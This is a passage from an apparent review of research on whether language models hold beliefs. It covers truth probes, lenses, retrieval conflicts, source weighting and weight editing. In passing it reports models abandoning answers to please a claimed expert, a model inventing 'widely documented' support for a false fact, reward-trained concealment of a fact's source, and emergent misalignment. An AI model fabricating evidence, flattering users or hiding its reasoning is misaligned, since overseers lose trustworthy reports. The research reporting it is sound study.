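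Anthropic's researchers introduced a third version, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measured how a small change in one layer's activations would change the model's output at that token and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. The lens multiplies $h$ by this average before the final step. The lens therefore lists words the activations tend to make the model say, even if it doesn't say them this time. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

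The Jacobian lens still reads single tokens, which can be ambiguous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of "photo", which could be part of "photoperiodism" or of some other word. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, describes the lens as useful mainly for generating hypotheses.

If the lens showed "closed" while a model was planning a route, that would suggest the closure figured in the planning. But the word could also appear during a drill, or while the model was rejecting a rumour. A word that showed the model's attitude to the closure would be more useful. Anthropic's researchers found that the lens showed "fictional" when Claude played another character, and someone could check whether a similar word appears during a drill.

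Another method copies activations into a second run of the same model, in place of the last word of a prompt such as "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and lets the model write a description. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) scores a candidate answer by how often it appears in these descriptions, across all the layers and tokens of the model's reasoning, and calls this score belief dominance. By the paper's definition of belief, a model that reads a false claim about the capital of France can have beliefs for both "Paris" and "New York" at once. This is a much looser sense of belief than taking something to be true, since a person can have New York in mind while rejecting it as the answer.

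### Probes that failed on the word "not"

In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann tested two early kinds of probe on LLaMA 30b, a model with 33 billion weights. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had developed the first kind, which used a small neural network instead of the single weighted sum. Their statements covered topics such as animals, cities, companies and scientific facts. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on all the topics except one and tested them on the remaining one. Depending on the layer, the probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of the scientific statements as true or false.

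They then negated some of those statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. They trained new probes after adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53% and 60%.

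A result below 50% suggests that the probes were detecting something that correlates with truth in plain statements but with falsehood in negated ones. One candidate is how strongly the words are associated with each other. In the example above, "Paris is not in France" might produce $(1.4, 0.6)$, close to the activations for "Paris is in France", and score 0.85 although it is false.

Collin Burns and colleagues designed the second kind of probe, which needs no labels. It is trained to give a statement and its negation scores that add up to 1 and are far from 0.5. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, it met both requirements almost perfectly but classified only 50% to 57% of the statements correctly. In the last layer, its scores averaged 0.97 for plain sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, so it had mostly learned to detect "not".

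They also argue that no amount of coherence could fix this. If $P$ is any property of a sentence $x$, such as being commonly believed, then

$$\Pr(x \wedge P) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P) = 1$$

so a probe for "true and commonly believed" would meet the first requirement just as well as a probe for truth.

### One truth direction or several

Later in 2023, Marks and Tegmark got better results in *The Geometry of Truth* with simpler statements, such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'", and larger models, including Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights. In the larger models, true and false statements of one type separated clearly along a straight line. Probes trained on number comparisons that used both "larger than" and "smaller than" sorted statements about Spanish words into true and false with over 95% accuracy. Including opposites in the training data helped, probably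 because it stopped the probe from relying on features that reverse when a statement is negated.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also disputes Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion, arguing that success with negation depends more on the model than on the probe. But it counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar.

A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on plain statements about cities at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on new plain statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers, they handled both. Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers, so their result probably isn't due to their choice of layer but may be due to the age of their model.

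Poulis and colleagues found that probes still transferred poorly between some kinds of statement in newer models, at least up to nine billion weights. A probe trained on statements counting two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the information was present, but in a different form. A probe used to check an update could fail in the same way. It might read "The Tarnwick bridge is closed" correctly but fail on "Two of the town's three crossings are open", even if the model works out the answer.

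Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, explain the mixed record by proposing that models have truth directions of varying generality. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of truth: by definition, by observation, by logic, in ethics and in fiction. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But the probes did little better than chance (AUROCs of about 0.55) when the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, and when it was instructed to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the cases together did well on all of them, so a probe's failure to transfer doesn't show that the model has no general truth direction.

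Training a model to predict text could produce such directions. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained a tiny one-layer network on data in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. The network first memorised individual facts, then learned to separate true from false because the truth of earlier statements helped it predict what came next. This supports Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that prediction can reward tracking truth. But a direction learned this way may partly reflect how reliable the surrounding text seems, and so vary with context.

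### Readings that change during a conversation

Truth readings should depend somewhat on context, since a model that has just read the council's notice ought to treat "The bridge is closed" differently. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models a premise about an unseen picture, such as "Four children are playing in some water", and probed the claim "The children are wet". The probes generally responded to the premises, but unrelated sentences often changed the scores too, when they should have had no effect.

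Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes. They put yes-or-no questions to Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, with each possible answer filled in, and read the activations at the answer. With $\phi$ as the probe's score before $\sigma$ is applied, they measured

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[ \phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-}) \right]$$

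where $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^{-}$ the false one. A negative margin means that the false answers look more factual than the true ones.

Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and showing it a few reversed answers was enough to make the margin negative. The probe might have been detecting only which answer the instructions called for, so the researchers fitted a new one on examples that included opposite-day prompts. They then replayed a conversation in which a model talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for questions about the conversation's topic still turned negative, while the margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's answers changed similarly, with accuracy falling from 78% to zero on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on the general ones.

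Another result makes it less likely, though still possible, that the conversation changed what the model believed. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth with each speaker. We would expect this from an actor reading both parts, but not from someone who believed one side. Lampinen and colleagues, who include Shanahan, also favour role-play as the explanation, though they tested only a few conversations. They found that science-fiction stories presented as the model's own writing changed the readings much less than conversations did.

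Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that truth readings changed less under role-play. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters such as Darwin, and used its internal activity to score false claims the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible ether. On a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones, fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. When asked "Are you sure?", the model maintained its claim just 14% of the time. A more thorough kind of character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model maintained 62% of its claims.

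The researchers compared this with models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice. Those models' truth scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and they defended 56% of the false claims in the test. The model with thorough character training defended its claims slightly more often, although its truth scores had moved less than half as far. Among the historical characters, a statement's score only weakly predicted whether the model would defend it (correlation 0.21).

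The two studies used different models, topics and ways of setting up the role, so their results may not conflict. A high reading for the closure just after an updated model has said "The bridge is closed" may reflect the role it is playing. A better test would be to read the same claim again in a fresh conversation that includes the notice but not the model's earlier answer.

### What is commonly said, and what is true in a story

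True statements often have other properties in common, such as being widely believed, easy to verify or likely as text. Marks and Tegmark tested whether their probes were detecting likelihood instead of truth. Models tend to give true statements like "The city of Paris is in France" a higher probability than false ones. Negated statements tend to show the opposite pattern, because "France" is the likeliest word after "The city of Paris is not in". Their best probes worked on both types. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at identifying true statements when these tended to be the less likely text. But Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from common belief.

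Testing whether a probe tracks truth or common belief would require popular misconceptions that the model reliably rejects when answering questions. A probe for truth should score these low, and a probe for common belief should score them high. New facts about an obscure town avoid the problem, since there is no common opinion about the Tarnwick bridge. But a probe might then detect only that those facts were stated in the context.

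Ying and colleagues found that their probes for facts about the world also separated "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" from false statements about the same story. This is useful for finding a general truth direction, but it means a high score doesn't show whether a model takes a claim to be true of the real world. To control for this, researchers could put the sentence about the closure into a council notice, a novel, a drill and a rumour that the council has denied, then compare its scores. If it scored equally high in all four, the probe would be detecting assertion, or truth within the text.

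This comparison still needs an independent way to know what the model believes in each case. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, warn that a prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes. That could be happening in Ying and colleagues' test with supposed experts. If someone with a doctorate says the answer is A, that is some evidence for A, so a model that switches to A may have been persuaded. Smith and colleagues recommend putting the model in closely related situations and checking how it acts. In the test with supposed experts, one could tell the model that the user had invented the doctorate. A model that had been persuaded should then return to its first answer.

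### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe is a separate program, so it can detect information that the model never uses. Levinstein and Herrmann compare it to a man who predicts share prices by reversing whatever his uncle says, because his uncle is always wrong. His predictions are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't what the uncle believes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that disabling the parts of a network that fed a probe but not the model's answer greatly lowered the probe's score and hardly changed the answers. Disabling parts that fed only the answer disrupted the answers but had little effect on the probe's score.

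*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports a similar gap in models trained to revise their estimates given new evidence. A probe's accuracy at decoding a model's choices predicted the model's behaviour, but its accuracy at decoding the estimates behind those choices did not. The researchers could not tell from the probes whether the model used those estimates.

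Researchers can test whether a model uses a truth direction by pushing its activations along that direction and seeing what changes. Marks and Tegmark did this while Llama 2 13B labelled Spanish translations TRUE or FALSE. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, for a model that labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones. The direction found by the standard fitting method scored 0.33. The direction found by subtracting the average activations for false statements from those for true ones scored 0.85. Used as probes, the two directions sorted the translations about equally well, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to what the model uses.

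The control for such experiments is an equally large push in another direction. When Marks and Tegmark used the direction for likely text, calculated by the same subtraction, the effect was still 0.70, perhaps because likely translations were nearly always the true ones. Ying and colleagues found that pushing along their most general truth direction made a smaller model slightly worse at preferring correct answers, while most subject-specific directions helped a little. A general direction could therefore help monitor a model even if the model doesn't rely on it.

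Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues changed decisions more successfully. When they strengthened the activity for one candidate answer, the model gave that answer in 67% to 85% of cases. This shows the activity influences what the model says, but strengthening "closed" might work just as well during a drill. A stronger test, following Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use, would lower only the truth reading for the closure and check whether the detours stop while other routes stay the same.

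### Differences that need not mean disbelief

A probe's scores are not the model's degrees of belief, because a probe is fitted to maximize its own accuracy. If "Paris is in France" scores 0.95 and "The Tarnwick bridge is closed", which the model has just read, scores 0.65, it doesn't follow that the model only half believes the bridge is closed. The lower score might come from the unfamiliar name or from the sentence's position in the prompt. People can believe both a fact they read this morning and one they have known since childhood, though they presumably store the two differently.

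Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before simple facts about cities turned the truth direction almost at right angles to the original in some layers. Sturgeon and colleagues applied a probe fitted on plain text to the same kind of statement inside a chat. In a deep layer of Llama 3.3 70B, the probe still ranked true above false with an AUROC of 0.92, but in layers 24 to 30 it was no better than guessing. Someone who read only those layers might think the model had stopped distinguishing truth from falsehood in chats. Training can also rotate the direction, so researchers who fine-tune a model should fit a new probe afterwards as well as try the old one.

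Researchers should also compare the closure with claims that reach the model in the same way. They could supply notices about several equally obscure bridges, including some notices that the model has good reason to accept and others that the council has clearly withdrawn. If the accepted notices also score about 0.65 and the withdrawn ones score 0.2, then 0.65 is the probe's normal score for an accepted notice.

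## Experiments that supply facts in the prompt or by retrieval

A system planning an ambulance's route through Tarnwick may have learned about the bridge from an old guidebook during training, while the council's notice in its context says the bridge is closed. Researchers have created many thousands of similar conflicts about films, capitals and invented companies, and recorded whether the model answers from its weights or from the text in its context.

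### How a retrieved passage changes an answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, combined a language model with a searchable copy of Wikipedia, which they cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. One network turned each passage $z$ into a list of numbers $d(z)$, and another turned the question $x$ into a list $q(x)$. The retriever then gave each passage a probability according to how well the two lists matched:

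$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(d(z) \cdot q(x)\right)$$

The system kept only the best few passages. The model worked out the probability of an answer $y$ from the question and each passage separately, and the system added up the results, giving more weight to better matches:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

To update the system, its operators replace the passages and leave the weights alone.

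Suppose someone asks whether the Tarnwick bridge is open, and the search finds the council's notice, with a match score of 2.0, and the guidebook entry, with 1.6. Since $e^{2.0}$ is 7.39 and $e^{1.6}$ is 4.95, the passages get probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. Given the notice, the model puts the probability of "closed" at 0.9. Given the guidebook, it stays at 0.05, which is also what its weights favour without any search. The result is

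$$0.60 \times 0.9 + 0.40 \times 0.05 = 0.56$$

so the system answers "closed". If the weights had a stronger hold, and the notice raised "closed" only to 0.5, the total would be 0.32 and the system would answer "open", even though the notice still ranked first.

The match score measures relevance, not credibility, so a rumour about the bridge could easily outrank the notice. Most current systems also put all the retrieved passages into the context together, so the weighing happens inside the network rather than in an explicit sum that people could inspect. To study this weighing, researchers usually skip the search and give the model the passages directly.

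### When models follow the passage

The early results seemed to contradict each other. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the right answer in passages with a wrong name. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, used fluent passages that supported a wrong answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time in the earlier study, but followed the passage about 96% of the time in the later one. Jeripity Venkata suggests that a passage with a swapped name is less convincing because every other detail still fits the original person. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment in the paper tests it.

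Jeripity Venkata's own experiments used 450 questions, mostly about films and books, each paired with a single false sentence, such as one giving the wrong director's name. Some models received only the sentence and the question. In another version, the model first answered the question without the false sentence, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the model was told that the document might contain errors and that it should use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

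| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The high figures for the sentence alone overstate how often the models gave up a correct answer. Without any document, they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so the false sentence often replaced a wrong answer or a guess. Once they had committed to an answer, most of them also switched more often on obscure facts than on famous ones. Claude switched on 95.3% of the least-read-about subjects and 71.7% of the most-read-about. A sensible reader likewise needs better evidence to abandon something she knows well.

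*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports tests by Marjanović and colleagues in which models resisted a passage more when the fact was more changeable. Changeability predicted resistance best, ahead of the fact's popularity. This result is harder to defend, because a reader should be quicker to accept that a bridge has closed than that a dead author wrote a different book. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity mattered and that the number of edits to a subject's database entry did not, but nearly all the facts in that study were ones that don't change, so the two studies may both be right about the facts they tested.

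The instructions have a much larger effect than any of this. Given the same false sentence, Claude gave the false answer every time when told to answer only from the document, and 7.6% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. A change that large is consistent with Claude accepting the sentence for the task without believing it. But the instructions also partly change the question. A person can follow an instruction to answer from a document, or to ignore it, whether or not she believes what it says. Even the version without instructions is ambiguous, because a sentence followed by a question about it looks like a reading exercise.

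Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, trained small models on text in which software had replaced most names of people, places and organisations with placeholders, so the models learned hardly any facts about named things. When these models had to answer from retrieved Wikipedia passages, they got 44.9% of one set of questions right, compared with 35.7% for ordinary models of the same size. They also declined to answer more often than the ordinary models did. This suggests that facts stored in the weights interfere with a model's use of the text it is given, at least in models this small.

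### Whether the source makes a difference

People usually consider who is telling them something. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested whether the phrasing of a claim affects models in a similar way. They phrased each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and compared how often 16 models with up to 30 billion weights then agreed with the claim. Appeals to authority and formal language made agreement more likely, while hedges and reports of what somebody's brother believes made it less likely. In two of the three model families, larger models agreed less often overall.

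Much of that is reasonable, but speaking to the model as if to a small child also increased agreement, and so did saying "Suppose London is the capital of France", which offers no evidence. A model that then answers that London is the capital is presumably working within the supposition. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish supposing from believing, so a high score can't show that a model's beliefs have changed.

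Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, kept the wording fixed and changed the source. They gave 13 models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and companies that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and attributed each table to an invented source. Because everything was invented, the models had learned nothing in training that favoured either table. Eleven of the models preferred information from government agencies and newspapers to information from private individuals and social media accounts.

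When the researchers showed the social media account's table twice, every model came to prefer it to the government's, although no additional source supported it. When they showed it once and named two accounts that agreed on it, the models still preferred the government's. The models therefore responded to the repeated text and hardly at all to the second account's agreement. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar finding by Naphade that several paraphrases of one argument can outweigh separate arguments on the other side.

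The retrieval formula has the same weakness. If the index holds three copies of the Tarnwick guidebook entry, their combined probability rises from 0.40 to 0.67 and the probability of "closed" falls from 0.56 to 0.33, even though neither the bridge nor the evidence has changed. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by 79% in one small model with extra training and a reminder to consider credibility, so the effect isn't a fixed feature of such networks.

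A source's track record is better evidence than its type. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote scenarios in which two observers disagree about something, such as where a parcel is. One observer's earlier reports had proved right seven times out of eight, and the other's four times out of eight. The researchers then exchanged the two records, left everything else alone, and measured how far the model's choice moved:

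$$\Delta = P(\text{choose B} \mid \text{B's observer has the better record}) - P(\text{choose B} \mid \text{A's observer has it})$$

If A and B are the only possibilities and seem equally likely beforehand, the better observer's version has a 7/8 chance of being right. A reader who relied on the records would therefore switch every time, so $\Delta$ would be 100 percentage points.

GPT-6 Sol scored exactly 100 points, Kimi-K2.6 88.3, Claude Opus 4.7 33.0, GPT-5.4 6.3 and Qwen3.8-27B zero. When asked directly, all five identified the observer with the better record at least 98.8% of the time, so the low scores don't come from failing to notice which record was better. Some of these models were using other evidence. GPT-5.4's choices moved by 70.2 points depending on whether the reports came from separate observations or a single one, which is also a good reason to change one's mind. But the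 order of the reports, which gives no reason to change one's mind, moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points.

Changing the prompt can narrow the gap between recognising a cue and using it, even without new evidence. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts in plain prose, the effect of the records on Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organising the facts by source did not increase the effect further, but adding a rule about how to weigh them raised it to 64.4. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan and colleagues (2024) gave models two conflicting paragraphs and found little correlation between the paragraphs that influenced the models' answers and those the models labelled convincing, so asking a model what it finds persuasive cannot replace such tests.

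Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap when the evidence itself was faulty. Their models read a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then gave their own estimate. One source reported a survey of 2,400 customers with an impossibly small margin of error, an interval 0.06 percentage points wide. A real survey of that size would give about 3.5 points. All six models nearly always spotted this when they were shown the claim alone and told to review its statistics.

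In the thread, the models mostly took the flawed source at face value. Pradhan and Goley scored each source's influence from 0, where the model's estimate matched the other sources, to 1, where it matched that source's figure. For Claude Opus 4.5, the same source scored 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. Some of this is because the models couldn't spot the flaw, since in another of the three scenarios they rarely caught it even when they saw the source alone. But in the customer case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the interval in 29% of its written reasoning and still endorsed the source in about half of those cases.

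A checklist of the exact statistical faults to look for lowered trust in valid figures as well as impossible ones, which Pradhan and Goley interpret as blanket scepticism. That interpretation seems slightly too strong for Opus 4.5, whose score fell by 0.39 for impossible figures and 0.18 for valid ones. Even so, an ambulance service could not count on a system to discount a forged notice just because it could identify the forgery when asked.

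### Training a model to treat the prompt as its own knowledge

Ordinary models often go along with a fact in the prompt but mention that it came from the prompt. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a single model that would instead treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew. They built on synthetic document fine-tuning, in which developers write many documents that treat a chosen claim as true and train a model on them. That method normally requires a separate training run for each set of claims.

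They had a language model write about ten thousand false facts, and then a few hundred articles, textbook passages and scripts for each one. Every training example began with a fact inside a tag and continued with a document that took the fact for granted. The training made the document's words more probable given the tagged fact:

$$\max_W \sum_f \sum_{d \in D_f} \log P_W(d \mid f)$$

where $D_f$ is the set of documents about fact $f$. Because each fact was already there in the tag, the model could do well by learning a general habit of writing as though the tagged fact were true. Sutradhar and Roger mixed in some true facts, so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood, and some ordinary requests with no fact or an irrelevant one. They also chose training settings that left the model's answers about a false fact unchanged when the tag was missing. A new fact therefore had a hold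 on the model only while it was in the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger tested the model on facts it had never trained on, putting them in the tag and asking questions that depended on them. A second model judged each response, including the written reasoning. Their "belief rate" is the share of responses that act on the fact and never cite the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it was 0.09 for the original model, a version of Qwen3 with eight billion weights. It was 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000, an average gain of about 0.1 for each tenfold increase.

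The model could also use the facts in less direct ways. For example, one tagged fact was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and one question asked for the approximate elevation of Canada's capital. On estimates like this, and on questions about a fact's consequences, the trained model did nearly as well as models trained on documents about that particular fact. On practical tasks such as debugging code or planning a trip, it cited the prompt far more often than those models did.

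One limit of these results is that the test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On false claims from two public collections, the belief rate was only about 0.16 after training on 100 facts, though it reached about 0.6 after 4,000. Also, the rise to 0.86 was in a small model. After training, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. Larger models may therefore be better at tracking the source of a fact.

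**Push-back.** Sutradhar and Roger also had a simulated user ask whether the model was sure, and then insist that authoritative references said the opposite. The original model kept to the false fact through both challenges in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model in 47%. Models trained on documents about the particular fact did so even more often. It is hard to know how often a model that believed the fact should keep to it. Giving in at once looks weak, because the user names no reference. But many of the facts were absurd, and the model's only evidence for them was a line in its prompt, which would be a poor reason to reject authoritative references.

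**Events after the cutoff.** Facts dated after the model's training text ended were an exception in every test. On these facts, the trained model fell short of models trained on the specific fact, because it tended to attribute the news to its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger explain this tendency by the model's lack of earlier knowledge of such events. Outside updates mostly supply facts of this kind, such as the Tarnwick closure. If a model has no other information about the closure, it is right to name the prompt as its source.

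**Readings from inside the model.** At the end of the tag, before any answer, the Jacobian lens's top ten words for the original model included an average of 0.534 words like "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. The trained model averaged 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones, so it no longer showed this sign of rejecting the false facts.

That could mean that the model took the facts to be true, or that it had stopped assessing whatever was in the tag. Another measurement slightly supports the second explanation. For untagged false statements in the prompt, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to about 0.3 in the trained ones, so training had weakened the sign even for statements that it had not taught the model to go along with. In the trained model, the count for a fact also did not predict how often the model would defend it under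 push-back.

In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on a tagged fact without naming the tag or the prompt as its source. The belief rate rose again, and the model withstood push-back in 55% of conversations, up from 47%. They warn that this reward makes the belief rate less trustworthy, because the model may have learned only not to mention the tag. In one failed attempt with a higher learning rate, the model reached a perfect belief rate by writing almost no reasoning, which left it nowhere to mention the prompt. The lens readings were not part of the reward, so they are a somewhat more independent check, but only on whether the model flags the fact as false.

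### Citing a source and believing it

The belief rate counts every mention of the prompt as a failure, so it does not distinguish a model that asserts the bridge is closed and credits the notice from one that only reports what the notice contains. A Tarnwick resident who has read the notice might say, "According to the council, the bridge is closed," and take the other road. She believes the bridge is closed because the council said so. A lawyer might say "according to my client" to keep her distance from a story she doubts. When an ordinary model follows a passage and names it, the attribution is consistent with either use.

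Knowing where a belief came from is also useful. If the council withdraws its notice, a resident who remembers reading it can drop the belief straight away, while one who has forgotten may go on avoiding an open bridge. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's conversations, the tag contained a false founding date for Netflix. When the user objected, the trained model replied that the details were "widely documented" and confirmed by reputable sources, though it had no such sources for the date. If belief has to respond to evidence, a model that has come to invent support for a claim is in one respect further from belief than before, even though its answers sound more convinced.

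*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a more relevant test. Researchers would ask a model the same question with a verified update, a plausible false one, too little evidence, or an instruction to answer within a made-up document. They would vary the text's date and origin separately from its persuasiveness, and count both warranted and unwarranted changes of answer. For Tarnwick, they could give the route planner the council's notice, a well-written forgery from an unknown address, a vague complaint about traffic, or the orders for a drill. A planner that believes things on good testimony should detour after reading the notice, whether or not it cites the council, and keep using the bridge after reading the forgery or the complaint. It should also detour for the drill, but only until the drill ends.

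## Experiments that change the model's weights

If the Tarnwick bridge will stay shut for years, the route planner's developers may prefer to put the closure into the model's weights so that the system doesn't have to look up the council's notice in every conversation. Knowledge editing and further training can both make a model answer "closed", so researchers mainly study what else changes with that answer.

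### A layer as a store of keys and values

Meng and colleagues called their editing method Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Before they could edit a model to place the Space Needle in Paris, they had to find where it stores such facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then added random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They repeated the noisy run while restoring the original activity in one place at a time. Restoring only layer 15 at the last token of the name brought back 8.7 of those points. At that token, the most important part of the middle layers was the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

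ROME treats one matrix in that part, $W$, as a table. A key $k$ is the list of numbers that stands for a subject, and multiplying it by $W$ gives a value $v$, a list of numbers that carries what the layer recalls about the subject. To store a new pair $(k_*, v_*)$, the method looks for a matrix $\hat{W}$ that returns the new value for the new key and otherwise disturbs the old pairs as little as possible:

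$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K - V\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The columns of $K$ and $V$ are the old keys and values. The solution is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

where $C = KK^{T}$ records how heavily the old keys use each direction. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. The change is "rank-one" because it consists of a single column of numbers, $\Lambda$, multiplied by a single row.

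In a toy version, each key is two numbers and each value is one number, positive for "open" and negative for "closed". Let $W = (1, 1)$, and let $C$ have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which means the old keys tend to be larger in the first number. The Tarnwick bridge has the key $(1, 1)$ and the value 2, and an editor wants to change the value to $-0.5$. Then $C^{-1}k_*$ is $(0.25, 1)$, $\Lambda$ is $-2.5/1.25 = -2$, and $W$ becomes $(0.5, -1)$, which gives $-0.5$ for the bridge. The value for another bridge, with the key $(1, 0)$, drops from 1 to 0.5, so it still counts as open. But the value for a bridge with the key $(0, 1)$ goes from 1 to $-1$, so the edit wrongly marks it as closed. The formula puts most of the change where the old keys tend to be small, which protects most other subjects but not all.

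To find $k_*$, the researchers averaged the layer's activity at the end of the subject's name over 50 short random openings. To find $v_*$, they searched for values that made the model produce the new answer when inserted at that position. Across 10,000 test edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to the edited question 99.8% of the time. But the calculation doesn't include the new fact's consequences, such as those for the bus that crosses the bridge or the ambulance that has to go round it.

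### Edits that did not spread

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen, Biran and colleagues used the term "ripple effects" for the further changes that an edit calls for. If the bridge is closed, for instance, the bus can't be running over it. They wrote test questions about these further changes and found that the leading editing methods often failed to make them, even though the questions stayed within two steps of the edited fact. Researchers were still working on the problem when *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* appeared in June 2026.

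Meng and colleagues also noted that their method changes an association in one direction only. An editor who has changed the model's answers about the Space Needle needs another edit to change its answer when asked for Seattle's best-known landmark. In 2023, other researchers found the same failure after ordinary fine-tuning and called it the reversal curse. Models fine-tuned on "A is B" often failed to name A when asked who or what B was. By contrast, a Tarnwick resident who hears that Mill Lane has the nearest open crossing can answer "Where is the nearest open crossing?" and "What is there at Mill Lane?" equally well.

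How much should change after an edit is often unclear, so Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, compared edited models with an ideal reasoner that follows the laws of probability. Suppose such a reasoner gives the closure a probability of 0.02 before any news arrives. It thinks a bus diversion has a probability of 0.95 if the bridge is closed and 0.05 if it is open. Its overall probability for a diversion is then

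$$0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98 \approx 0.07$$

A reasoner who learns for certain that the bridge is closed must raise the probability of a diversion to 0.95. If an edited model outputs "closed" but still assigns the diversion a probability of 0.07, the edit has changed an answer without producing the obvious inference.

Nobody knows all the probabilities a commercial model should assign after an edit. Hase and colleagues therefore generated noisy sentences from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and trained a language model only on these. They fitted a probability model to the same sentences and used it to calculate the exact right response to every edit. The language model's probabilities consistently differed from the correct ones. The experiment provides little evidence about larger models with richer training, but its result can't be explained by researchers guessing the right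 answers wrongly.

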